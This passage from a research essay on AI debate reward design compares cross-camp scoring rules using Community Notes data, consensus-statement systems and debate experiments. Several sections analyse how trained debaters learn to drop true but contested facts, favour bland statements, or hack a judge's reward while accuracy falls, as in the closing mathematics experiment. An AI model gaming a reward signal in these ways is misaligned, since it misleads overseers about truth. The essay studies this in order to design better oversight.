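The L judge alone would endorse 90 true claims and 60 false ones, for a precision of 0.60 and a coverage of 0.90. Requiring both judges to endorse a claim raises precision to 0.90 and cuts coverage to 0.27. This rule excludes 57 of the 60 false claims that L would endorse, but also 63 of the 90 true ones.

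Most of the gain in precision comes from the R judge, whose acceptance alone would give a precision of 0.86. R judges have a motive to look for faults in a claim that suits L, so their acceptance is better evidence than L's. The reverse would be true for claims that suit R. An advantage of requiring both camps is that the designer doesn't need to know which side a claim helps, because the camp with more reason to object always has a veto.

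The product rule penalises the debater who has the facts. A true claim about injuries that 90% of one camp and 30% of the other accept scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The argument about officers waiting in emergency departments, which 60% of each camp accept, scores 0.36. A debater who has to choose between them will learn to leave out the injury figures, although they bear more directly on whether the plan is good.

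### How a set of true claims can mislead

A panel can endorse only true claims and still give a false picture of a dispute. Suppose the camps disagree about 100 facts, the evidence favours L on 80 and R on 20, and the panel never endorses a falsehood. Suppose also that each camp accepts 90% of the truths that suit it, but R accepts only 10% of those that suit L, and L accepts 30% of those that suit R.

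The panel then endorses, on average, 7.2 of the truths that suit L (80 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 5.4 of those that suit R (20 × 0.9 × 0.3), a split of 57 to 43. Someone who read only the endorsed claims would think the two camps were right roughly equally often, when L was right four times as often as R.

The distortion comes from a difference in how often the camps accept unwelcome truths, not from low coverage alone, and it favours whichever camp concedes less. If each camp accepted 20% of unwelcome truths, the panel would endorse 14.4 truths that suit L and 3.6 that suit R, which is the correct 80–20 split. If R accepted only 5% of unwelcome truths, 60% of the endorsed truths would suit R. Judges who understood the rule would therefore have a reason to concede nothing.

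The difference would also affect the debaters' training. If accepting a truth counts as siding with the debater who defends it, then under the zero-sum difference in minimums, *a* + *b* − 1, an honest debater scores 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0 for a truth that suits L and 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2 for one that suits R. Where L is right, training therefore gives a debater no reason to prefer the truth to the falsehood that suits R, because both score 0. If R accepted only 5% of such truths, the honest debater would lose 0.05 and the falsehood would score higher, even if every judge were sincere and nobody intended this result.

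### Accurate notes that nobody sees

Community Notes seems to have made roughly the trade-off in the first example. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) summarises emerging research as suggesting that published notes tend to be accurate, at least in some domains. It adds that the algorithm may neglect claims that are verifiable but still contentious.

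Stewart and colleagues cite earlier research finding that only about 10% of notes get published. That figure doesn't measure the share of inaccurate posts that receive a note, because some unpublished notes are wrong or duplicate a better one. *Fact-check?* (2026) provides a closer measure, using posts whose accuracy users had questioned. In each of ten named topics, between 49% and 58% of these posts were accurate. Inaccurate posts received a visible note more often than accurate ones in every topic, but the share of all queried posts with a visible note ranged from only 1.9% in sports to 5.1% in technology. If all those notes were on inaccurate posts, and all the posts not counted as accurate were inaccurate, notes reached at most about one in eight inaccurate posts in any topic.

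The best-known figure on unpublished notes comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *How X's Community Notes System Falls Short on Misleading Election Claims* (2024), which reports that X never showed 74% of the accurate notes in its sample. The researchers started with notes from 1 January to 25 August 2024 that contained words such as "ballot" and "voter", and kept the 3,192 posts whose notes had at least 150 ratings between them. Of these, 470 were in English and made checkable claims about US elections or candidates. The researchers matched 283 of those to an independent fact-check that called the claim false or misleading. They counted a note as accurate if it explained the problem, linked to a reputable fact-check and agreed with it.

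The report found accurate notes that X wasn't showing to the public on 209 of the 283 misleading posts. The 74% is therefore a share of posts, although the headline is about notes. Another 20 posts had a visible note, and the report doesn't clearly account for the other 54. If those 54 had no accurate note and all 20 visible notes were accurate, then 229 posts had an accurate note, and 209 of them (91%) didn't show one to the public.

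The sample isn't typical of X, because the threshold of 150 ratings selects posts that attracted a lot of attention and the search terms select disputes about voting. Of the 209 posts, 152 claimed that the 2020 election was stolen or that Democrats were importing illegal voters. Anyone who distrusts professional fact-checkers will also distrust a measure of accuracy based on agreement with them. The Center is also a campaigning group that wants tighter regulation of platforms. Elon Musk sued it in 2023 over its reports on X, as the Columbia Journalism Review notes, and it defeated the lawsuit, according to Silicon UK's *X’s Community Notes Fails To Stem US Election Misinformation*. However, the Center describes its method in enough detail for others to dispute it.

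The way the notes failed is the most useful detail for designing a debate reward. Only one of the 209 was marked "not helpful". The rest still needed more ratings or more agreement, so nearly all failed because the system had reached no verdict, not because it had rejected them. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the programme's first four years, cites research that found accurate notes less likely to succeed on more polarising content. It also reports that a small fraction of low-quality raters can keep helpful notes from being published, much as a few stubborn R judges could in the example above.

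### Which party's posts get notes

If one party's supporters post more falsehoods, an unbiased system will correct them more often. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 English-language notes that contributors proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts that person followed. Among the 19,569 notes that reached "helpful" status, 70% were on posts by Republicans and 30% on posts by Democrats.

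That ratio is the product of two smaller ones. Contributors proposed about 1.5 times as many notes on Republican posts, and those notes were about 1.5 times as likely to succeed (10.4% against 6.8%). The difference in success remained after Renault and colleagues adjusted for the topic and for the poster's verification status, follower count and number of posts.

Renault and colleagues conclude that Republicans share more misinformation. Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394, so the difference isn't explained by Republicans posting more. The paper also considers whether Democrats are overrepresented among contributors, which could inflate the number of notes proposed on Republican posts. The requirement that both sides agree before a note is published should then shrink the gap between the parties, but the gap grew.

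Other evidence supports this. In one of its checks, *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* found that untrustworthy sites made up 11.3% of the links Republican politicians posted in 2020–2022, up from 5.9% in 2016–2018. For Democrats, the share was below 1% in both periods. These figures depend on someone's ratings of whole websites, though the trend was similar with two independently compiled databases.

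A sceptical commentary on the website Science 2.0 says that Democrats request twice as many notes as Republicans, and argues that this, rather than a higher error rate, is why Republicans are caught twice as often. Research cited in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) does find that contributors tend to write critical notes on the other party's posts and to rate the other party's notes as unhelpful. But requests can't explain much, because *Request a Note* (2025) could trace notes to the request feature on at most 12.1% of the posts it studied. Even among posts for which somebody had requested a note, those by Republicans were more likely to get one.

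Cross-party agreement also doesn't guarantee an unbiased count. In the example with 100 disputes, the split of endorsed facts depended on how willing each camp was to accept unwelcome ones. If Republican raters were 1.5 times as willing as Democratic raters to approve a correction of their own side, that alone could produce the difference in success rates. There is little evidence on whether they are. In Twitter's April 2022 survey, Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to find the selected notes helpful, which suggests the opposite. If Republican raters are harder to persuade, the published notes understate the difference between the parties.

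*Believing and sharing misinformation, fact-checks, and accurate information on social media*, a study of COVID-19 beliefs, suggests that partisan gaps may reflect the issues researchers pick more than innate differences between the groups. A party will look more misinformed when its leaders have adopted false claims about current issues. Among posts with helpful notes, Renault and colleagues found that Republicans wrote 82% of those on health but 64% of those on the economy.

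A real difference in what the two parties posted seems the most likely explanation for much of the gap in this period, but 2.3 shouldn't be taken as the size of that difference. For designers testing a debate system, an equal number of wins for each camp is a poor sign of neutrality, because a fair panel would produce unequal results whenever the evidence is unequal. Community Notes at least shows that a cross-camp rule doesn't force equal results.

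### Debates before mainstream and sceptical judges

A note is a short text that raters accept or reject. Debate adds an exchange of arguments, which could make a camp more willing to accept unwelcome truths and recover some of the lost coverage. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Each session covered one of 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether cloth masks block fewer droplets than surgical ones.

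GPT-4o served as both debaters and, for comparison, as the single expert in consultancy. Both formats ran for three rounds. Judges could question the AI systems, which could cite misinformation sites as well as reliable ones. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each format.

| Judges | Debate (before → after) | Consultancy (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
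| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. That is encouraging for a reward based on shared movement, because on average both camps moved toward the truth. However, the averages don't show how often both groups moved the same way on the same claim, which is what the shared-shift rule would reward. Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and by 4.7 points for sceptics. The difference for sceptics was not statistically significant, partly because they also improved with a single adviser.

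Debate mainly protected mainstream judges from being talked out of correct answers. They switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards debate. All 68 people did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Such judges may do better in any format. The claims also weren't a severe test of the problem in this section, because sceptics began only two points less accurate than mainstream judges. If the evidence had clearly favoured one group's worldview, the starting gap would have been much larger.

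Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants. These persona judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% when the debaters didn't. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o with no persona 69.8%. Rahman and colleagues see this as promising for oversight. But for a designer who wants to simulate a camp, judges that are more accurate than the people they represent are a problem, because a panel of them would overstate how many unwelcome truths the real camp accepts. After debates, the persona judges also matched the verdicts of the corresponding sceptics less often than the model without a persona did (64.8% compared with 70.4%).

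The team repeated the study on about 180 climate claims using only AI judges. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judges' accuracy fell sharply. Debate gave steadier results, although GPT-4o was sensitive to which side spoke first. About four in five of the claims were true, so a judge that always answered "true" would have looked quite accurate.

### When judges start with opposite beliefs

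Carro and colleagues built the starting gap into their 2026 experiments, which involved 507 people across all the formats. Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, but the judges' opposing beliefs were about matters such as supersonic aircraft, which didn't involve party loyalty. R judges in a police debate might be harder to persuade.

Debate can move two camps further apart, as it did with some AI judges in the same study. Carro and colleagues used instructions to give Claude Sonnet 4 judges either a true or a false general belief. After debates, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the false belief. The shared-shift rule would give no reward for average shifts like these, even though the evidence favoured one side. Among Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with the false belief, however, accuracy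 rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The choice of judge model could therefore determine whether honest debaters get any reward on such questions.

Pooling separate verdicts worked better than making judges agree. With people, a simple majority vote after the debate was right 62.5% of the time, nearly as often as the confidence-weighted vote (65.3%). Discussion after the debate did not make people more accurate (63.0% before, 62.2% after). In panels of three identical AI judges, forced consensus hurt accuracy because outnumbered judges gave way. They changed their answer 54% of the time when the panel had to agree and 25% of the time when it didn't. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels where most judges had started with the true belief.

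The mixed panels of seven AI judges did gain from discussion. In these panels, outnumbered judges with the wrong general belief adopted the right answer 27.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the right belief abandoned it 11.1% of the time. In panels of identical models the pattern reversed, with 8.6% adopting the right answer and 16.5% abandoning it. So it helps to have different kinds of judge, and it seems wise to take each camp's verdict before the camps can pressure each other.

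The human data also show a small version of the tradeoff between precision and coverage. After the debate, 61.3% of all judgments were correct. Among judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were correct, but these made up only 27.6% of the total. A panel can be more accurate if it gives no verdict on most questions, whether it filters by confidence or by agreement between camps.

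### Is silence safer than a partisan mistake?

Defenders of a cross-camp rule can reply that failing to endorse a truth is better than endorsing a partisan falsehood. A panel that endorses a falsehood gives it authority, and the camp that knows it is false will stop trusting the panel. The mistake is even worse in training, because the debater learns to repeat whatever earned the reward. If a true claim goes unrewarded, a debater may still persuade the panel later with a better argument for it.

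In the first example, requiring both judges avoids 57 false endorsements but gives up 63 true ones. It is the better rule if a false endorsement does at least 11% more harm than a missed truth, which is easy to believe for many questions. If the panel is advising on a reversible decision next year, waiting would do little harm.

But waiting does harm when people act in the meantime. A correction to a false claim about where to vote is useless if it arrives after the polls close. On average a Community Note takes 15 hours to appear, by which time the post has reached about 80% of its audience, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample, the 20 posts that got a visible note had 50 million views in total, while the notes had just under 4 million.

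Silence also favours whoever benefits from the status quo. If the city keeps sending police until the panel endorses a change, R judges can win by refusing to accept the injury figures, and people will go on getting hurt. The same rule would favour L if medical teams were already in place and the records showed they were failing.

Readers who know that a panel checks claims may also take a missing endorsement as a sign that the claim failed. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* found that showing fact-checks on some posts affected how people judged accurate posts that had no label.

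The argument for withholding a reward is weakest in training, because the debater also learns from missing rewards. A debater that earns nothing for reporting injuries, and something for mentioning officers' waiting times, will stop reporting injuries. Missing rewards would only slow training if they were random, but when they fall mainly on truths that one camp dislikes, the debater learns to avoid those subjects.

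### Ways to recover the lost truths

The most direct remedy is to ask judges about the facts and the choice separately. They could first answer "Do fewer people get hurt when medical teams respond?" and then "Which arrangement should the city choose?" The designer would score the first answer against the city's records and use the cross-camp score only for the second. An R judge might then concede the injury figures more easily, because they could still vote for police on grounds of public order.

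This won't settle every argument about facts. Somebody has to decide whether a bruise counts as an injury, and whether to include injuries to responders. Where there are no records, the designer needs experts, and R judges may think the experts belong to the L camp. A politically mixed group could draft the factual summary instead. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026), an experiment on writing notes about political posts, raters found notes by teams more helpful than notes by individuals. Politically diverse teams did better on Republican posts, but team composition made no difference on Democratic ones. The benefit of working together shrank when members knew one another's politics, so hiding party labels from the drafters would be sensible. Helpful notes can still be inaccurate, so the summary would need checking.

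Another option is to give more weight to judges who have been right before. In the first example, acceptance by R multiplies the odds that a claim is true by six (30% divided by 5%), while acceptance by L multiplies them by only 1.5. But no weighting of the two camps would justify endorsing the claims that only L accepts, because 57 of those 120 are false. The designer would have to find better judges within L. If some L judges still accepted 90% of true claims but only 20% of false ones, then 77% of the claims they accepted and R rejected would be true, and it might be reasonable to endorse them.

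The track record must come from questions whose answers later became known. Community Notes instead rewards raters for matching the eventual consensus. A rater who supports an accurate but contested note earns no credit if the note never gets a verdict. Carro and colleagues based their weights on the judges' own confidence, which requires no answer key. But Rahman and colleagues found that judges were overconfident, especially when their stated confidence was above 80%, and training debaters on a confidence-weighted vote would reward them for making judges more overconfident. Weighting by track record may also give one camp more influence than the other. Accuracy could justify that, but the designer would have to defend both the test questions and the result to the camp that lost influence.

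A third approach is to publish the disagreement, for example "90% of L judges and 30% of R judges accepted this claim after the debate", along with the evidence each debater cited. In the first example above, this would separate claims that only L accepts (53% true) from claims that neither camp accepts (16% true), which a pass-or-fail rule treats alike. Readers would also see contested corrections in time to use them. The drawback is false balance, since reporting that the camps disagree can make a question look open even when the evidence is overwhelming.

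Reporting disagreement is useful to readers but doesn't give debaters a reward. If the designer drops every disputed debate from training, debaters get no practice on the questions where one camp is wrong. It would be better to send a sample of disputed factual claims to people who can check the records, and reward the debaters once the answer is known. This is slow and covers only claims that somebody can eventually check, but it encourages the debater with the accurate injury figures to keep using them.

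## Whether the rule rewards bland positions

A debater that stops citing injury figures because one camp won't accept them can safely replace them with a statement that nobody can object to. Under the minimum rule, the platitude "Everyone in a crisis deserves the right kind of help" has already beaten a real argument about nurses' training. Similar statements could do well under any score that depends on approval from both camps.

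### Telling a bland statement from an agreement

A statement is bland if it rules out few of the options under discussion, commits to no trade-off, or leaves out the disputed point. A designer can check all three. Suppose the city gets three kinds of mental-health calls: those from care homes, others with no reported weapon, and those with a reported weapon. It could send either police or a medical team to each kind, so there are eight possible plans.

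| Statement | Plans ruled out | Cost it accepts | Says who should respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone in a crisis deserves the right kind of help." | 0 of 8 | None | No |
| "Send a medical team to care homes, even if it arrives ten minutes later." | 4 of 8 | Slower arrival | For care homes |
| "Send police if there is a weapon and medics otherwise, even if we pay for two crews all night." | 7 of 8 | A second crew | For every call |

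The first statement is bland on all three counts. The care-home statement is a discovered agreement if most judges in both camps already wanted medics there but each camp assumed the other didn't. Most L judges wanted medics for every call and most R judges wanted police for nearly all of them, so the weapon statement is a compromise in which each camp has given something up. To tell a discovered agreement from a compromise, the designer can ask judges which responder they prefer for each kind of call before showing them any statement.

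The count depends on which plans are on the list. "The city should never send the army" rules out a plan that nobody proposed. The list should therefore include only plans with real support, for example from at least 10% of the judges.

### Consensus statements for small groups

Designers of language models that write consensus statements also select statements for approval, which creates the same incentive to be bland. In the 2022 system built by Bakker and colleagues, a reward model predicted how much each member of a group would agree with each of 16 drafts. The groups had four or five people in the UK, who had each written a paragraph on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. The main version of the system chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement, and participants then rated it from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality.

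The team used the agreement ratings to train the reward model. They trained the drafting model only on statements rated highly for quality, regardless of their agreement ratings, so that the drafts would keep taking a range of positions.

The group started out divided in about half the rounds. In 40.8% of those rounds, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. Participants preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time, although the members hadn't written their opinions to win agreement.

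A platitude could also get everyone to "somewhat agree". To check for this, Bakker and colleagues sometimes left one or two people's opinions out of the drafting without telling those people. On a seven-point scale, they agreed with the statements 0.47 points less than the people whose opinions the model was given, though they rated the quality about the same. A pure platitude should have pleased both groups equally, so the statements must have contained something specific to the opinions used to draft them. But the difference is small, and it doesn't show that the statements kept the disputed point.

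One of their published examples, picked at random from those on divisive questions, shows how it can get lost. One person wanted lower speed limits to cut pollution and deaths, another wanted lower limits only in built-up areas, and a third was mostly happy with the current ones. The system's statement called the limits appropriate and proposed stricter enforcement near places like schools, along with education about the effects of speeding. The statement isn't empty, since it answers the question, but both people who wanted some limits lowered got enforcement and education instead, with no mention of what either would cost.

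### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's later system, the Habermas Machine, added a round of criticism. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will reach agreement if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five.

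As before, participants write their opinions privately and a model drafts statements. The reward model then predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule, the Schulze method, uses these predictions to pick which drafts to show the group. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule chooses one. Each person privately critiques the winning statement, the system drafts revisions based on the critiques, and the group ranks those too. Finally, participants choose between the best original statement and the best revision.

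The Schulze method compares statements two at a time, and a statement that beats every other one wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method uses the sizes of the majorities to pick a winner. Nearly identical drafts don't split the vote, which is useful when one model writes them all. Rankings also remove an incentive to exaggerate. With averaged agreement scores, people might gain influence by overstating how much they like or dislike a statement, as the later paper *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out.

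In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements averaged about 20 words longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate set of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators' and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view.

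The critiques helped. In three sets of groups totaling 1,692 people, participants chose the revised statement over the original between 64% and 68% of the time. People might like a text more just because they worked on it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank revisions by two versions of the machine, only one of which was given the critiques. The groups still preferred the revisions that used the critiques.

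The researchers also used numerical representations of the texts' meaning to estimate how much each opinion influenced the wording. In the first round, majority and minority opinions had influence roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, minority opinions had more influence than their numbers would predict. This suggests that a critique round could reduce blandness, because participants can ask for a missing point to be restored.

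The main results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative UK sample, although the same team ran it. So seeking approval in groups of five doesn't seem to have produced empty statements, at least by the raters' standards, but nobody counted how many options the statements ruled out. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that aiming for endorsement in much larger groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". A panel of 100 judges may be closer to that case than to a group of five.

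They suggest merging opinions in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for everybody. Residents could read the statements at each stage and see where a point had disappeared. This would make blandness easier to detect, but each merger could also drop something contentious.

### What critics say about seeking consensus

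*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that a high ranking doesn't show why a statement ranked highly. Participants might have considered one another's views and reasoned their way to common ground, or the model might have found a framing that everyone could tolerate. The paper argues that the 2024 result is insufficient to distinguish between these explanations, not that it is wrong. A cross-camp score based on approval has the same problem, so the designer needs a separate check on what the judges have approved.

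Others question whether consensus should be the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that seeking consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be structured to end in consensus. Clyde made a similar criticism of bridging in 2022, asking whether climate advocates should soften deeply troubling news because a softer version would bridge more views.

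Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object to the Schulze method because it lets a slight majority override everybody else. Minorities had influence on average in the 2024 experiments, but that doesn't guarantee any to the minority in a particular group. They propose a guarantee called the proportional veto core, under which any 30% of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the possible alternatives to it. For 60% of the voters, the threshold is just over 40% of the alternatives. In simulations with preferences written by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a sizeable group could have blocked.

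This veto would stop a majority from adopting an insult, but it could make blandness worse. Suppose 40 of 100 judges belong to camp R, and 70% of the model's drafts are platitudes that every R judge prefers to the weapon compromise. R can block a draft if its judges all prefer a little over 60% of the drafts to it, so they can block the compromise and hold out for a platitude. If only 30% of the drafts were platitudes, R's judges would also have to agree that many specific drafts were better than the compromise. Chooi and colleagues say that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. For debate, removing the vague drafts before any vetoes would also make sense.

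### What the peacebuilders endorsed

The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders voted on statements about a much harder conflict. Some of the statements Konya and colleagues report are quite general. For example, "We all must condemn violence and promote human dignity" had at least 93% support in each of the three groups. This statement leaves open who should do what, and few peacebuilders could reject it.

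Other statements took a position. All three groups ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first among their demands to world leaders, with at least 92% support in each group. That statement specifies two actions and their timing. "We must all demand the end of occupation and settlement expansion" is also specific, and its minimum support, 84%, was the lowest of the ten published statements. The highest minimum, 96%, was for recognising both peoples' right to self-determination, which rules out any agreement that denies one side this right but doesn't address borders. Being more specific may have reduced support somewhat, but the voters didn't simply favour the vaguest statements.

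The process also yielded what look like discovered agreements. Before the joint dialogue, each group met separately and listed its "red lines", the words or actions it would not accept from the other side or use itself. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza said they wouldn't accept calls for forced displacement. Israeli Jews said their own side should not talk of deporting Palestinians. Konya and colleagues caution that such pairs of red lines are related but not equivalent.

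In one case, the facilitators reached agreement by making the wording more precise. Israeli Jews had listed justifying the 7 October attack as a red line, and some people worried that this would also forbid explaining why it happened. The facilitators decided that claiming the attack was morally right would cross the line, but analysing its causes would not. A vaguer rule would have been easier to write, but each side would have had to guess what it could say.

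Konya and colleagues acknowledge that people with different views agree more easily on abstract statements, so methods that rely only on agreement may have a "natural bias towards anodyne statements". They call for automated measures of how concrete a statement is. People less committed to peacebuilding than the study's participants might have agreed only on the general statements.

### When bridging hides the subject

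A ranking can produce the third kind of blandness, dropping the disputed point, by favouring precise statements about something else. Milli and colleagues studied this with data on 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They found that a simple form of bridging can improve the quality of the websites among the top-ranked links, but can also push links about controversial topics down the ranking.

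Suppose three gardening links have approval of 80%, 75% and 70% in the less approving camp, while three policing links have 45%, 35% and 20%. A feed with room for three links would show only the gardening ones, even if every policing article were excellent. Milli and colleagues suggest that systems that rank across many topics may need to take the topic into account. For example, the feed could compare policing links only with one another and show the highest-scoring one, even though its 45% is lower than any gardening link's score.

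The question in a debate about police and medical teams sets the broad topic, but debaters still choose which points to raise. Under the product rule, the argument from injury figures scored 0.27 and the one about officers waiting in emergency departments scored 0.36. Suppose other arguments about injuries average 0.20 and those about waiting times average 0.35. Subtracting these averages leaves the injury argument with 0.07 and the waiting-time argument with 0.01, so the debater no longer has a reason to avoid injuries.

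This extends the suggestion well beyond what Milli and colleagues tested, and a trained debater might exploit it. If arguments about the police chief's private life usually score 0.05, a slightly less offensive one would earn credit for doing better than usual. The designer would need to decide in advance which points are relevant and give no credit for the others.

### Why opposing answers help

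Debate is less likely than consensus statements to reward blandness if the designer assigns the two answers. One debater must argue for medical teams and the other for police, and the judges report which answer they support. "Everyone in a crisis deserves the right kind of help" gives no reason to favour either, so it would move no judges and score zero under the shared-shift rule. The argument about waiting officers scored 0.04. The bland debater would also have wasted a turn, while its opponent could use its own turn to give a reason.

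The advantage disappears if judges rate each argument separately, because they can approve of a platitude without changing their answer. The advantage also weakens if debaters choose their own answers. A debater could pick "The city should send the right responder to each call". If the reward depended on the final verdict, this answer would start with a large lead, like any popular answer.

Rewarding movement removes that lead and gives the opponent a reason to show that the answer is empty. The opponent might ask, for example, who should respond when a man is shouting in the street at three in the morning. But this works only if judges treat failing to answer the question as a reason to withdraw their support, and it doesn't work if both debaters choose the same empty answer.

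Even an assigned answer can become bland if its wording is vague. Suppose the question is whether the city should "make more use of medical teams". The debater arguing for them could say that a trial in one district on weekday mornings would be enough. L support might rise from 80% to 85% and R support from 20% to 45%, for a shared shift of 0.05. That is a larger shift than the argument about waiting officers produced, but the R judges have agreed to much less than the L judges wanted.

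The designer should therefore write the answers in full before the debate, such as "On calls with no reported weapon, the city will send a medical team without police, starting in January." Debaters could explain this answer but not change it. Judges should see the full text again just before they vote.

Fixed answers also prevent debaters from proposing a compromise the designer didn't think of. A consensus-statement system could help by drafting specific plans before the debates begin, and people whose views are missing could add their own. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents represent individual users and can submit a statement if the existing ones seem to omit an important position. Each debate would then compare two plans, although covering every pair of eight plans would take at least 28 debates.

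### Requiring a specific position

A designer could also build specificity into the reward, for example by multiplying a statement's approval in the less approving camp by the share of plans it rules out. The platitude scores zero because it rules out nothing, even if 95% of each camp agrees with it when asked only whether it is true. The care-home statement, with 80% approval, scores 0.80 × 4/8 = 0.40, and the weapon compromise, with 60% approval, scores 0.60 × 7/8 = 0.53.

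But multiplication lets high specificity make up for low approval. A plan that rules out seven of the eight options and has only 46% approval would score 0.40, the same as the care-home statement, although most of one camp rejects it. A minimum requirement for specificity seems safer. For example, the designer could consider only statements that rule out at least half the options, then rank those by approval. The care-home statement would come first and the compromise second. Whether that order is right depends on whether the city needs a complete plan now or can start with the part that both camps want.

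Debaters may respond by adding useless detail. "Send two nurses in a green van" sounds more specific than "Send a medical team", but it rules out no more of the eight plans. A fixed list of plans therefore protects against padding, but not against invented precision, such as a claim that injuries will fall by exactly 37%. The opponent or a fact-checker would have to challenge such a claim.

Somebody also has to decide which plans a statement rules out. The designer could show the statement to people from both camps who haven't seen the debate and ask which plans it allows. If L readers think it permits medics at every call and R readers think it permits only a weekday trial, the camps haven't agreed. This test would also catch some double-coded language, because it shows what each camp thinks it is agreeing to.

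### Making room for distinct views

Another response to blandness is to stop looking for a single winner. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* explains that designers could prompt the Habermas Machine to point out where people disagree, or use a different method to produce several statements that represent a group's various views.

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) adds a guarantee to such sets. Its example is a platform for fans of two basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks, where the only posts both sides support are about Kadeem Allen, who played for both teams. Bridging would fill the feed with posts about him and leave out much of what the fans care about.

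Their guarantee is called justified representation. When a platform with *n* users highlights *k* comments, any group of at least *n*/*k* users who all approve of the same comment must include at least one person who approves of a highlighted comment. With 100 users and five highlighted comments, this applies to every group of 20 or more who approve of the same comment.

The researchers tested this on comments about campus protests from two Remesh sessions, each with about 300 participants. For each of ten questions, they scored every comment by its approval in whichever group (left, centre or right) approved of it least, then selected the eight highest-scoring comments. On average, 15% of participants approved of none of the selected comments. When they instead chose comments to satisfy the guarantee first and filled the remaining places by score, the average fell to 4%.

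The change lowered total scores slightly. The original sets' total scores averaged 1.06 times those of the new sets, partly because one or two comments were always enough to meet the guarantee. In the worst case, a set of eight comments could lose seven-eighths of its score. But if the users form three groups and each group has at least one comment that all its members like, the ratio of original to new scores can't exceed 8/(8 − 3) = 1.6.

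These results come from reordering old comments. Participants voted on only a few comments each, so the software estimated many of the approvals. Revel and colleagues say the method still needs testing on a live platform.

The guarantee keeps groups from being excluded, but it allows bland selections. If everybody approves of one platitude, that platitude represents every group by itself, and the other places can go to more platitudes. Stronger versions, which entitle larger groups to more comments, allow this as well, since a set of comments that everybody approves of satisfies them. Justified representation can also require including an insult. If 20 of 100 judges approve of the jibe about uniforms and nothing else, a set of five arguments has to include it.

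For debate, representation is therefore more useful for choosing answers than for rewarding arguments. The designer could remove vague plans, then pick four of the eight so that no group of 25 or more judges with a plan in common is completely left out. That would cut the pairs from 28 to six, and every debate would still be about a plan that rules something out.

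## Testing a scoring rule before using it

The arguments for and against each reward have so far relied on illustrative numbers and evidence from other settings. An experiment could replace some of this guesswork by training debaters on several rewards and comparing what they learn. The best existing template for such an experiment is the mathematics experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

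### A training experiment with an answer key

The experiment used one Google DeepMind model in two roles. As Alice, it wrote a solution to a competition-style problem, and as Bob, it wrote a critique of that solution. A smaller model then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remainder. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy, not to set either reward.

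When Alice trained without Bob, her reward from the judge kept rising while her accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him and 77.3% when the researchers trained Alice directly on the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the answer key. The stability is more useful than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a designer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

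The researchers also tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guesses. A judge can't score well on it just by approving everything, even when most answers are right. The coefficient fell steadily when Alice trained alone but held up much longer in debate.

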